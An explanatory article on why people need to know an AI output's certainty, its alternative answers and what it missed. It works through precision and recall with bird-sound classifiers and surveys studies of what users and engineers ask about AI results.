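# Why users and developers need to know the certainty of an AI result, its alternatives, and the results that were missed

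## What are the certainty, the alternatives and the missed results of an AI output?

The output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it returns for a given input, such as the name of a plant in a photograph, a warning on a bank payment, a list of documents, or a paragraph of text. Most outputs reach people with no further information. A plant app, for example, shows a name but not how likely the name is to be wrong, which other names came close, or whether the photograph contains a second plant that the app missed.

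*Certainty* is the system's stated or computed probability that its result is right; many sources call it confidence. An *alternative output* is another answer the system could have given to the same input. A *missed result* is something the system should have reported but did not. Statisticians call this a false negative. In generated text it is an omission, such as a summary of a patient's record that leaves out an allergy. How useful this information is depends on who receives it. A *user* acts on a result without having built the system, while an *engineer* builds, tests or repairs the system.

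The word "alternative" is ambiguous. When a bank's software refuses a loan, one person who asks about alternatives may want to know whether the software came close to returning "approve" for that application. Another may want to know which application would have succeeded, such as the same one with a higher income. Only the first person is asking about alternative outputs. The second wants a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the result. A refusal can have a certainty of 99%, with no rival answer worth mentioning, and still have a simple counterfactual explanation. An applicant who learns only that "approve" had a certainty of 45% still doesn't know what to change.

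### From scores to reported results

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled. For a new input, it computes a number for each category, which is higher when the input resembles that category's examples. A formula then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. If only one category can be right, the scores usually add up to 1, so one score can rise only if others fall. If several can be right, each category is scored separately.

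BirdNET, a free program that recognises animals by sound, works in the second way. According to *Living Together, Singing Together* (2024), it cuts a recording into three-second segments, gives each detection a score from 0 to 1, and can report several species in one segment. Two birds may well sing at once, so a second species with a high score is not necessarily an alternative to the first. Language models generate text by repeating a similar process. They score every fragment of text that could come next, pick one, add it, and score again.

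The program reports results that score above a *threshold* and drops the rest. BirdNET's users can set this threshold themselves.

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability but may not be one. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) describes such scores as unitless. A higher score generally goes with a better chance of being right, but the relation differs between species. In *Hearing to the Unseen* (2023), every coal tit detection that scored above 0.267 was correct. In *Needle in a haystack*, Allen-Ankins, Roe and Schwarzkopf (2026) searched over 2 million hours of Australian recordings for 74 threatened species. Across the 33 species for which they could compare scores with the chance of being right, a score of 0.99 meant a median chance of only 0.83. The arithmetic below assumes that certainty is a true probability. This requires calibration,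 which means that the stated certainty matches the share of results that turn out right.

### A search for a bittern

The Eurasian bittern is a marsh bird that hides in reed beds and is seldom seen in the open, but BirdWeather's *Great Bittern* notes that the male's booming call reveals its presence in spring. The species is therefore well suited to detection with microphones and recognition software. *Enhancing an Avian Sound Recognition Model's Detection Precision via Logistic Regression* cites a 93.7% success rate for one such program in detecting the presence of bitterns. The following example uses fictitious round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

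A conservation group records 10,000 sound clips in a marsh, and 200 of them contain a bittern's call. The software flags 300 clips, and 160 of those flags are right. The other 140 flags are wrong, and the software misses 40 clips that contain the call.

| | Bittern in the clip | No bittern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

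The software has raised 140 *false alarms* (also called false positives), which are reports of something that was not there, and missed 40 clips. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that are right, is 160 out of 300, or 53%. Its *recall*, the share of the clips it should have reported that it did report, is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

A clip that the software did not flag has a 99.6% chance (9,660 out of 9,700) of containing no bittern. This figure is correct but nearly useless for judging whether the search was thorough, because a fifth of the bittern clips are among the unflagged ones. The figure is high because bitterns are rare. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the clips and would miss every bittern.

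Rarity also affects precision. The software raised a false alarm on 140 of 9,800 empty clips, about 1.4%. This example assumes that this rate and the 80% recall stay fixed. With 2,000 bittern clips in the 10,000, the software would flag 1,600 correctly and about 114 wrongly, a precision of 93%. With only 20, it would flag 16 correctly and about 143 wrongly, a precision of 10%. So a precision figure from one marsh does not apply to another where bitterns are rarer or more common, even for the same software.

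Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO), a research charity, offers a classifier for 22 mostly nocturnal European bird species. BTO's *Classifier Technical Specifications* lists the classifier's precision and recall at several thresholds, measured on labelled recordings held back from training. Three of the species show how much the loss of recall at a strict threshold varies.

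| Species (precision / recall, %) | Threshold 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corncrake | 94.0 / 86.8 | 99.1 / 80.8 | 99.7 / 78.2 | 100 / 57.2 |
| Quail | 88.3 / 89.3 | 95.2 / 71.4 | 96.3 / 55.7 | 100 / 4.3 |
| Tengmalm's owl | 95.7 / 99.5 | 99.0 / 97.8 | 99.5 / 96.0 | 100 / 68.5 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.99, every quail detection is correct, but the classifier finds only about one in 23 of the quail. By default, BTO exports only detections above 0.9 to limit false alarms. So before users see any results, someone has already chosen which errors they will encounter.

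The best balance between recall and precision depends on the use. *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026) advises biologists to choose by how much harm each error does. They should favour recall when searching for a rare species that must not be missed, even if people must then sift through many false alarms, and precision when an alert triggers an expensive response. In medicine, *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) describes a tool that directs physicians to regions of a tissue image to assess for cancer. Its developers tuned it to avoid misses, because a physician looks at each suggested region anyway and a false alarm does little harm.

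However, choosing a threshold is circular even for a group that knows how much false alarms and misses matter to it. *All Thresholds Barred* (2024) used synthetic data to show that the threshold that best balances the two depends heavily on how common the calls really are, which is usually what the survey set out to learn.

### Whether to check, what to check, and whether to go on looking

Certainty bears on whether to check a result. A check costs something, and so does a mistake that nobody catches. Checking pays when

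chance of error × cost of the mistake > cost of the check.

If a volunteer takes 5 minutes to check a clip against reference recordings, and a false bittern record wastes 100 minutes because somebody drives out to an empty reed bed, she should check any clip with more than a 5% chance of error (5 divided by 100). Those are the clips with a certainty below 95%.

This simple form assumes that a check catches every error and that correcting an error takes no time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, makes neither assumption. Its light checks catch only obvious errors, deeper checks take more effort because they involve recomputing the answer or consulting an expert, and a worker who finds an error must then spend effort redoing the task. Suppose the volunteer's check catches four in five errors and each correction takes 20 minutes.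 Each error she catches now saves 80 minutes instead of 100, and the break-even point rises to 5 ÷ (0.8 × 80), or about 7.8%.

The volunteer could also discard a doubtful clip without listening to it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which deals with verifying the reasoning of AI models, compares the expected loss from accepting an answer, rejecting it and running a strong check, and derives a rule with two thresholds. Suppose that losing a real bittern record counts as a loss of 500 minutes. With the simple 5-minute check, the volunteer should then accept clips above 95% certainty, discard those below 1%, and listen to everything in between.

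*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) contrasts a label alone with a report that includes certainty, such as (1, 0.99), which in its example of checking computer code means "correct, with 99% confidence". With only a label, a person can rely only on the system's record over many cases. For the volunteer, every flagged clip then has the same 47% chance of being a false alarm, so she checks all 300, which takes 1,500 minutes.

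Suppose the software now gives 100 of the flagged clips a certainty of 98% and the other 200 a certainty of 31%. That still makes 160 real bitterns, 98 in the first group and 62 in the second. She accepts the first 100 clips without listening, expects to lose 200 minutes to two mistakes among them, and spends 1,000 minutes on the rest. The total is 1,200 minutes, so the certainty figures have saved her five hours. They would have saved her no time if the software had given every clip a certainty close to 53%.

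Some tasks, such as deciding whether a research paper deserves publication, depend on judgement and have no settled right answer. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann use the term "output uncertainty" for case-by-case doubt about whether a result is the desired one, and they point out that in such tasks this doubt would persist even with an entirely accurate model. An error there is a result the user would have disagreed with after doing the task herself. Zhang and colleagues also ask that the effort of spotting an error stay in proportion to the frequency and complexity of the task. Five minutes of checking may be reasonable for one odd clip but unworkable for hundreds of clips a day.

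Alternatives affect what to check. For example, two flagged clips might each have a 60% probability of containing the bittern. The chance of error is 40% for both, so both go to the volunteer under the cost rule. The first clip has one serious alternative, such as wind across the microphone, at 38%, while the second has eight alternatives at 5% each.

For the first clip, she can play recordings of wind and a bittern side by side and listen for what separates them, since those two answers together hold 98% of the probability. For the second clip, the bittern and any one rival would cover 65%, and she would need the bittern and six rivals to reach 90%. A list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, is called a *prediction set*. The first clip's set would have two members and the second's would have seven. For the second clip, she would probably do better to ignore the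 list and listen again, or to pass the clip to somebody who knows marsh sounds well.

Software may compute an alternative without showing it. BTO warns that its classifier can confuse distant barking dogs with some owls. Its developers trained the classifier with a separate category for dogs but leave that category out of the exported results. A user who gets an owl detection therefore cannot see whether "dog" came second, although knowing this would tell her what to listen for.

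The number of missed results helps a user decide whether to keep looking. The 40 missed clips are among 9,700 unflagged ones, and listening to all of those at 5 minutes each would take 808 hours, or about 20 hours for each bittern clip found. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if avoiding a miss is worth more than 20 hours of listening. Lowering the threshold would take less time, since some of the missed clips may have scored just below it. But the volunteer does not know that 40 clips were missed. As far as she can tell, the number could be 4 or 400, and finding out takes separate work.

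Software can show a result's certainty and alternatives beside it, but a missed result has no line on the screen where such information could go. A classifier at least gives the missed result a score below the threshold, while an allergy omitted from a generated summary leaves no entry at all.

Checking the reported results does not reveal what was missed. For *Automated detection of gibbon calls from passive acoustic monitoring data* (2024), researchers checked all 3,046 detections from recorders in the Danum Valley in Malaysia and found 285 false alarms, a precision of about 90%, but they could not estimate recall for those recorders effectively. *Large-scale bioacoustic detection using semantic segmentation* (2026) shows how much a detector can miss even when few of its detections are wrong. Its detector of fin whale calls had a precision of 94% and a recall of 80% on held-back recordings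 from the array that supplied its training data. At 16 stations of another network on the sea floor, precision was higher, at 97%, but recall was only 33%, ranging from 9% to 53% by station. A biologist reading the detections from those stations would have found almost nothing wrong with them, even though the detector had missed two-thirds of the calls that people had marked in the recordings. It did much better on calls that stood out clearly from the background noise.

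The problem is most acute when a search finds nothing. Allen-Ankins and colleagues found 41 of their 74 species at one or more sites. The other 33 could have been absent, or the search could have missed them. The researchers suggest investigating further when a species is not detected at a site where it should occur.

### When the information is worthless

Information is useful for a decision only if it could change the action taken. If a false bittern record takes 3 minutes to correct and a check takes 5, the volunteer should accept every clip, whatever its certainty. *PA-User* (2026), a computer simulation of people reading AI-generated material, has the same behaviour built in. Its simulated user accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, remaining effort and the stakes, which the paper sets at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday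 questions. When the stakes are set to zero in every field, the user always accepts.

At the other extreme, if the group's rules require a person to hear every flagged clip, certainty can change only the order of the work. Alternatives lose their value when each plausible answer calls for the same response. For example, if a clip could be a bittern or another protected bird, and either one is enough to stop the reed cutting, nobody needs to tell them apart before calling off the mowers.

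Whether missed results matter depends on the question. A group that only wants to know whether bitterns use the marsh needs one confirmed call, so the 40 missed clips make no difference. Confirming presence can also be quick. Allen-Ankins and colleagues used BirdNET to confirm a species at a site in 102 cases. The highest-scoring detection was genuine in 83 of them, and at least one of the top ten was genuine in 97. They still thought checking the detections was crucial, because at some sites all the high-scoring detections of a species proved false. Missed clips do matter to a group that wants to know whether bitterns call less often than last year, because a drop from 160 correct flags to 120 could mean fewer calls, or a windier spring in which the software missed more of them.

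## What do users of AI results ask to know?

A certainty figure was useful to the volunteer in the marsh because it changed which clips she played, but someone in her position might not think to ask for one. Lim and Dey (2009) studied this question in two experiments, reported in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*. Context-aware applications sense something about the user's situation and act on it without waiting for a command.

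In the first experiment, 250 people considered four such applications and wrote in their own words what they wanted to know. In the second, Lim and Dey offered each of 610 people one type of information and asked them to rate its importance on a scale up to 7.

| What people wanted to know | Asked unprompted (%) | Importance when offered (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| How certain the application was | 1.7 | 5.25 |
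| What outputs it could produce | 2.9 | 5.62 |
| Why it did not do something | 8.2 | 4.57 |
| Why it did something | 19.0 | 5.27 |

Without prompting, people asked about the reasons for an application's actions about eleven times as often as they asked how certain it was. When Lim and Dey offered the information, people asked for both equally often. Among the four types of question (why, why not, certainty and possible outputs), possible outputs rose from third place to first, and "why not" dropped from second to last. Possible outputs are the closest of the four to alternative outputs, but the match is loose, because someone who asks about them may want a list of everything the application can do rather than its second choice in one case.

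Lim and Dey concluded that people want information more once they know it is available. If so, few people ask about certainty because it doesn't occur to them that a program could supply it. Another explanation is that participants could rate a type of information highly without having to spend time on it or choose it over another type. This can't explain the whole increase, since "why not" was rated a full point below possible outputs, but it may account for some of it.

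Users also wanted to know more when an application had behaved inappropriately or when the situation was critical.

### High stakes and unusable numbers

Later researchers disagree about how much users care about certainty. Vorm's *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, which has no references later than 2017, reports a workshop where graduate students of human-computer interaction read short stories about five invented systems. One system recommended cancer treatments, and the others traded mutual funds, predicted which job applicants would do well, chose advertisements for a social network, and suggested films and restaurants. Each story stopped where the reader had to decide whether to follow the system's recommendation. The students wrote down every question they would ask the system before deciding, then sorted the questions into groups.

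The students also ranked the five systems by how much was at risk, with the cancer system at the top and the restaurant system at the bottom. For the most critical decisions, they considered the system's confidence and uncertainty the most valuable things to know. They thought a manager deciding whom to hire would want to know about uncertainty, while a patient would care more about the system's past record and whether the advice was based on the patient's own data. However, they argued a good deal over users' roles, and Vorm did not find much agreement.

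In the workshop, the group of questions called "confidence" included how the system measures its confidence and what level of risk it assumes the user will accept. Under "uncertainty", students asked whether the system had solid data or was making assumptions. None of the example questions was directly about how likely a recommendation is to be right. The workshop therefore supports a link between stakes and a broad interest in doubt, but it is only indirect evidence of demand for a certainty figure.

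Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, found much less enthusiasm. They interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about AI products that mostly supported analysis and decisions. They showed participants cards from the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a collection of questions that users might ask about an AI system. The questions covered the training data, the output, the system's performance, how the model works in general, and why it gave one result and not another. There were also three kinds of question about changed inputs. The participants said which questions they had heard from their users and, if time allowed, sorted the cards by priority.

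The card for "why" and "why not" often ranked first. Performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. Several designers dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. One pointed out that people don't use percentages to tell each other how confident they are, and called a confidence of 67% "a stupid and hard to use metric".

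The students and designers disagreed partly because the students imagined making the decision themselves, whereas the designers reported on other people and had products to ship. Liao and colleagues note that product teams often worry about users trusting the AI too little. Some designers feared that accuracy measured on test data would differ from what users experienced in practice, and that the difference would put users off. A team with that worry has a reason not to show uncertainty, whatever its users might want.

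The designers were also objecting to certainty given as a bare percentage. In the same interviews, one of them said that users of a tool for managing sales inventory would want to concentrate on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Those users want certainty information in a form that shows them what to do. A figure of 67% isn't enough for that, because whether to check a prediction also depends on the effort of checking and the consequences of an error. Similarly, the designers thought an explanation of performance should help users judge whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose.

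### Asking the people who use the app

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Eight wanted the app to display its confidence. One of the eight said that without a percentage there was no way to gauge how correct an answer was. A ninth user wanted the app to show that a match might not be exact, or to give a broader answer instead, such as "some kind of wren", which is less detailed but more likely to be right.

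These users made their requests before the researchers showed them any mock-ups of explanations. But they had more prompting than the people in Lim and Dey's first experiment, because the interview included a survey based on the question bank.

Identifying birds for pleasure is a low-stakes activity, yet some birders want to know how certain an AI result is, so high stakes cannot be the only reason people want this information. Skill may also matter. According to Kim and colleagues' list of participants' experience with birds, the eight who wanted a confidence display were five of the six intermediate birders, one of the seven beginners and two of the seven experienced birders. With groups this small, the pattern could easily be chance, but it would make sense if beginners had no way to follow up a doubtful identification and experts could simply look at the bird.

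Participants with little knowledge of AI asked for a certainty score less often than specialists did (two of seven, compared with three of five). That would fit Lim and Dey's account, since people who work with AI know that such scores exist.

Other users wanted help checking Merlin's results, which they could ask for without knowing anything about machine learning. When several birds sing at once, users have trouble working out which sound led Merlin to which name. One user wanted the app to mark the part of the recording it used to identify each species. Three wanted it to specify the type of sound it had detected, because one species may have several songs and calls.

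Requests for alternatives are harder to find among Merlin's users, possibly because the app already gives them some. It responds to a photograph or recording with a list of the birds that match it best.

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that people sometimes wanted to see other possible answers and sometimes disliked them. In 2019 they recruited 32 people in Greater Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants considered hypothetical AI tools for pricing a house, predicting their risk of diabetes, judging whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to recognise birds for an exam. For each purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the tool or learning from it, participants first said what they would want explained. They then chose and ranked cards showing different forms of explanation.

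One participant reasoned that the bird tool was only 85% accurate overall, and so wanted to see similar birds and how the AI identified them, to learn which mix-ups were likely. Another found that a card showing similar birds with several different names offered too many choices. A third worried that a card contrasting two lookalikes would teach the wrong one. Both objections make sense for someone studying for an exam, who wants to remember one correct name, but a birder deciding what to write in a notebook might welcome such a card.

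These cards showed other birds that resemble the one in the photograph, so they were not strictly alternative outputs. Certainty was in the deck because Jin and colleagues had classed it beforehand as necessary supplementary information, together with the input, the output, the training data and the system's performance. They also distinguish certainty from performance, which the IBM designers blurred in their complaints. Certainty concerns one result, while performance concerns the whole system, and a person may have no interest in average performance but still want to know which of today's results to doubt.

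### How far a request is evidence of need

People who ask for information about an AI result have thought of a use for it, but they might not use it well. Experiments are needed to test whether showing users the certainty of a result improves their decisions.

Users' stated wishes can mislead even as a measure of their interest. The survey of Merlin's users covered ten kinds of question about the app, and for each one, most or all of them said they were curious or already had a good idea of the answer. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten of the 20 showed little inclination to look for answers, although several would read some documentation if it were easy to get. One said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". Another preferred not to know how the AI reached its results, so as not to "ruin the mystique". The high ratings in Lim and Dey's second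 experiment therefore seem weaker evidence of interest, since giving a rating takes even less effort than a web search.

What people have already done to check results is better evidence. Some Merlin users had tested the app themselves long before anyone interviewed them. They clipped recordings or removed the location to see whether the answer changed, and they played the sounds of other animals to the app. These users clearly wanted to know when they could trust it, even if they had never asked for a certainty score.

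Users' silence is even weaker evidence of what they need to know. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented, and the court sanctioned them. The lawyers needed to know that those decisions did not exist, whether or not they thought to ask, because that information could have changed what they did. This is the same test as in the volunteer's case.

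Vorm came close to that test by asking students for questions whose answers would affect the decision. But the students had no decision to make, and the questions people imagine asking about a cancer treatment may differ from those they ask when they are ill. The designers in the IBM interviews had seen real users at work, but could report only what those users had said or what they themselves had noticed. No single method solves this, because people answering freely leave out information they don't know they could have, and people who are prompted also ask for information they would never bother to look at.

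### Questions about what the system missed

Missed results show up even less clearly in these studies than certainty or alternatives, partly because the researchers gave them no category. There is none among Lim and Dey's types, the seven groups that Vorm's students formed, the nine kinds of question in the question bank, or the ten in the Merlin survey. The performance card in Jin's deck came nearest, since a report on performance can include a table of right and wrong results like the one for the bittern. People can't rank a card that isn't in the deck, so these studies can't establish that users don't care about misses.

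Questions about missed results are most often called "why not" questions. For example, someone who heard a wren but doesn't see it in a birdsong app's list will ask why the app left it out. Liao and colleagues found that users tend to ask these questions when a result surprises them, and that designers struggled to answer them. Software could highlight the words that led to a result, but this did not explain why the expected result was missing.

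The 8.2% share of "why not" questions in Lim and Dey's first experiment does not measure demand for missed results, though. Some "why not" questions are not about missed results, such as when an applicant asks why the bank's software did not approve a loan. More importantly, a person can ask why a wren is missing from the list of birds an AI heard only if they noticed the wren themselves. Someone who did not hear it sees a plausible list and has no reason to ask. Such questions therefore concern misses that people have already caught, which are the ones they least need help with.

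Questions about the kinds of mistake a system makes come closer to asking about missed results. In the IBM interviews, one participant said that doctors put up with many false alarms because missing a tumour is "life changing". Liao and colleagues place this under the question of what kind of mistake a system is likely to make. Several designers thought that users should hear how a system trades precision against recall, because knowing this might change what they do. A doctor who knows whether developers tuned a tool to avoid misses or false alarms can interpret an empty result accordingly. In Vorm's workshop, a student asked under what circumstances the system had been wrong in the past, which covers misses and false alarms without separating them.

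Laypeople asked about the self-driving car's missed results by giving examples. One participant in Vancouver still did not know what would happen if a dog jumped out of nowhere, and wanted to see extreme cases. Another complained that cards with typical traffic scenes gave too little information about driving at night or in different weather. Neither used a term like recall, but a car that fails to detect a dog has missed a result, and both participants wanted to know about such failures before getting in.

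The home-made tests of Merlin looked for false alarms, where a user imitates a bird and the app names a species. To catch a miss, the user would have to play the app a recording of a known bird and see whether it names no species. That takes more preparation, and above all the user must be able to recognise the bird without the app.

Researchers could use Lim and Dey's method to test demand directly. They could offer people an estimate of what a system had probably missed, such as "about 40 more calls", and see whether people value it more than the rarity of unprompted questions about missed results suggests. Ratings alone would have the same weakness as before, so it would help to require people to spend a few minutes to get the estimate.

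### What people check in conversations with language models

Users who doubt a language model's answer can question it immediately, so researchers can study what users ask to know from real conversations instead of imagined situations. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of conversations dating from 2023 to 2025. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their collection.

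A language model sorted the users' messages into categories. It labeled a message *checking* if the user asked for evidence, the grounds for a claim or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?". It labeled a message *challenging* if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and *accepting* if the user carried on without doing any of these.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in which they replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. This is much higher than the 1.7% who asked about certainty in Lim and Dey's study, but the figures measure different things. The 28.7% includes requests for sources and every objection, as well as questions about certainty such as "Are you sure?" The users in these conversations also had an answer they meant to use, whereas Lim and Dey's participants were responding to scenarios.

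Users had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. The program that detected appeals to authority was right only about two times in three. Even after allowing for its errors, roughly 16 answers appealed to authority for each one that included an address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. Biswas and Lin found this for Perplexity, where many answers that appeared to cite something had no source left in the record.

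Users checked answers slightly more often, relative to accepting them, when the answers contained words of uncertainty, as we would expect if awareness creates demand. If users check 10 answers for every 100 they accept, the figure for hedged answers would be about 11, with the topic, model and answer length held equal. Challenges were also about 4% more common relative to acceptance. In conversations about technical help, hedged answers came with 8% more checking but 14% less challenging, again relative to acceptance. A user with a broken program may take "this might be the cause" as an invitation to investigate. But these are associations in recorded conversations, and harder problems probably produce both more hedging and more questions.

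The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user would do next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict the user's reply, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.551. Those based on the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, which is better but still weak.

Scrutiny also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five replies of the relevant kind, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged them at least about 71% of the time. Conversations about technical help fell in that tenth in 14% of cases and conversations about writing in only 5%, so an average demand for certainty across all users would describe neither group well. The difference may reflect the consequences of mistakes, since bad code tends to fail in front of the user, while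 a dull paragraph has no settled right answer to check it against.

The same data allow a second, rougher test of the awareness account. A user who has asked for a source once knows that the assistant will respond to such requests, and so might ask more often afterwards. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, scrutiny was not consistently more likely after an earlier instance of it. Their main estimates ranged from about 3 percentage points less likely to 4 points more likely, depending on the length of the conversations they included. Some users may have had nothing further to ask after a good answer to their earlier question. Across all conversations, scrutiny was 25.5 percentage points more likely after an earlier instance, but most of that difference reflects some conversations being more sceptical than others.

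These counts are probably incomplete. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the language model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, which gives an estimate of precision. Nobody measured recall, so the number of checks that the labelling missed is unknown. The chat also doesn't record checks made elsewhere, so a user who looked up the answer, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting it.

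This scheme has no label for omissions. A user who writes that the summary left out an allergy would probably count as challenging the answer, but a user who doesn't notice and goes on to the next question counts as accepting it.

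## What do engineers need to know to trace an error?

A user who notices that a summary has left out an allergy can add it, but an engineer has to find out why it is missing, whether other summaries have the same fault, and which part of the system to change. Three interview studies asked practitioners what they want to know about AI systems, though none was mainly about tracing errors.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, often for military command or intelligence analysis. In interviews averaging 23 minutes, the participants answered seven prepared questions, such as what they needed to know about an AI system to fulfil their responsibilities. The researchers used the answers to write a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in each role want explained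 and whom they need to be able to ask.

Participants needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They asked about data more often than about the system's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the system had been trained on, what data it was using now, and whether the two matched. In the Playbook, Hoffman and colleagues say that developers need access to a collection of cases typical of the settings where the system will be used, and need to be able to change the inputs and see what happens to the outputs. People who evaluate systems need to be able to reach the developers when a system does something bizarre.

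Users and engineers differed less than the researchers had expected. End-users also wanted explanations that would help with troubleshooting and wanted to explore a system by "poking around". Most participants had worked in more than one role, so what people need to know may depend more on what they are doing than on their job title. The study contains little about repairs, however. Hoffman and colleagues found that the ability to debug a system, an item on an earlier list of requirements, had not come up in their interviews.

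*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people at 10 organisations who develop or use large language models (LLMs). Only 2% (one or two people) mentioned a certainty figure for each output. This is close to the 1.7% who asked about certainty unprompted in Lim and Dey's first experiment. A log of inputs and outputs came up in 4% of the interviews, and the ability to trace errors and outputs in 9%. Many more people wanted to know about the decisions behind a model's design (53%) or the system's rationale for an output (47%).

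Only developers mentioned certainty (14% of them), and only people who worked with customers mentioned the log. Developers may have left logs out because they already have them. The groups were small, and the researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the exact percentages mean little. Some people who deploy AI systems also admitted that they knew too little about possible harms to ask for the relevant information. As with users, the fact that they didn't ask for it is weak evidence that they don't need it.

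*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* by Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) shows a clearer difference between engineers and users. It draws on interviews with 14 machine learning (ML) practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Three participants described explanations as a debugging tool for developers. Data scientists could use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a result, to explain results to technical colleagues. They had no standard method for end-users, and ten of the 14 participants found it hard to explain their systems to people without technical training.

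The same explanation can be useful to an engineer and useless to a user because only the engineer can act on it. If a loan model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, an engineer can remove the postcode and retrain the model, while the applicant could change that input only by moving house.

### Four causes behind 40 missed clips

Suppose that the software reports a bittern when its score is at least 0.5, and that somebody has already done the hard task of identifying the 40 bittern clips it missed. All 40 clips look the same to the volunteer, because the software flagged none of them. The engineer's log also contains the software's certainty, the alternatives and a record of the inputs, which the engineer might use to trace the errors.

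| Missed clips | In the record of inputs | Bittern score | Highest score for another species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Yes | 0.4 to 0.5 | Low |
| 9 | Yes | Low | High |
| 8 | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 5 | No | None | None |

The engineer starts with the record of inputs, which lists every clip the model received. Five of the missed clips are not on it, because a fault in the file transfer cut some recordings short. If the software enters a score of 0 for clips it never received, these five look like clips in which the model found nothing. Without the record of inputs, the engineer might spend weeks retraining the model to recognise them. The engineer should instead fix the transfer and run the clips again. At its usual recall, the software should then find about four of the five.

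Eighteen of the missed clips scored just under the threshold, so lowering it to 0.4 would recover them all. Suppose this also adds 90 false alarms. The software now flags 408 clips, 178 of them correctly. Recall rises from 80% to 89%, and precision falls from 53% to 44%. At 5 minutes a clip, the volunteer needs nine hours to check the 108 extra clips, or half an hour for each extra bittern clip. Searching all the unflagged clips would take her far longer, at 20 hours per bittern clip, but the group still has to decide whether the extra calls are worth nine hours of her time.

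The remaining 17 clips have low bittern scores, but a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. The engineer can use the ranked alternatives to divide these clips into two groups. In nine clips, another species has a high score. If that species is an owl, the engineer should listen for one, because the clip may contain both birds. If there is no owl, the model has confused the two birds. It may need more labelled recordings of both, or some of its existing recordings may be mislabelled.

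In the other eight clips, no species scores much above zero. The calls may be faint, or wind may be drowning them out. If a person can hear the bittern easily, training the model on more distant calls might help. If even an expert struggles to hear it, the group would do better to move its microphones.

Users seldom receive the information needed for this diagnosis. An engineer with only an export of high-scoring detections, such as BTO's default export, could not tell these four causes apart.

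### Finding errors that belong together

An engineer cannot listen to 40,000 clips, but programs can help by looking for groups of similar errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes these programs, whose task is called slice discovery. Given a trained model and a set of labelled inputs, they look for "slices", which are groups of inputs that have something in common and on which the model is less accurate than on the data as a whole. The engineer does not have to guess which inputs cause trouble. Many of these programs represent each input as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar inputs, and then look for clusters that contain many errors.

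*Domino* (2022) proposes testing these programs on models whose weak groups are already known and counting how often a program finds them. This is necessary because most public datasets have no labels for such groups.

Even a convincing group can suggest the wrong cause. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work which found that when a model does badly on a discovered group, it often does no worse than usual on all the inputs that fit the group's description. Suppose the software misses 20% of 200 bittern clips, and also misses 20% of the 50 that have rain in the background, or 10 clips. If a program picks out a group of 12 rainy clips that includes all 10 misses, rain will look like the cause because the group leaves out most of the rainy clips that the software got right.

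The engineer should therefore treat "rain causes misses" as a hypothesis and test it on every rainy clip. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* presents a tool that helps with this test by collecting all the inputs that fit a given description.

Errors that look alike may have different causes. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) therefore groups inputs by how the training data influenced their results. It also identifies the training examples that contributed most to a group's errors. The engineer still has to work out what is wrong with those examples.

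### Tracing an error to faulty labels

Either a person or a program can mislabel training data. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a programmer who trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals and finds that it labels a small car as an animal. The cause is a faulty script that labelled all five cars in the training data as animals. She can't find the cause by working backwards through the code, because the model depends on every training example. Correcting one car's label makes no difference either, because the other four are still labelled wrongly.

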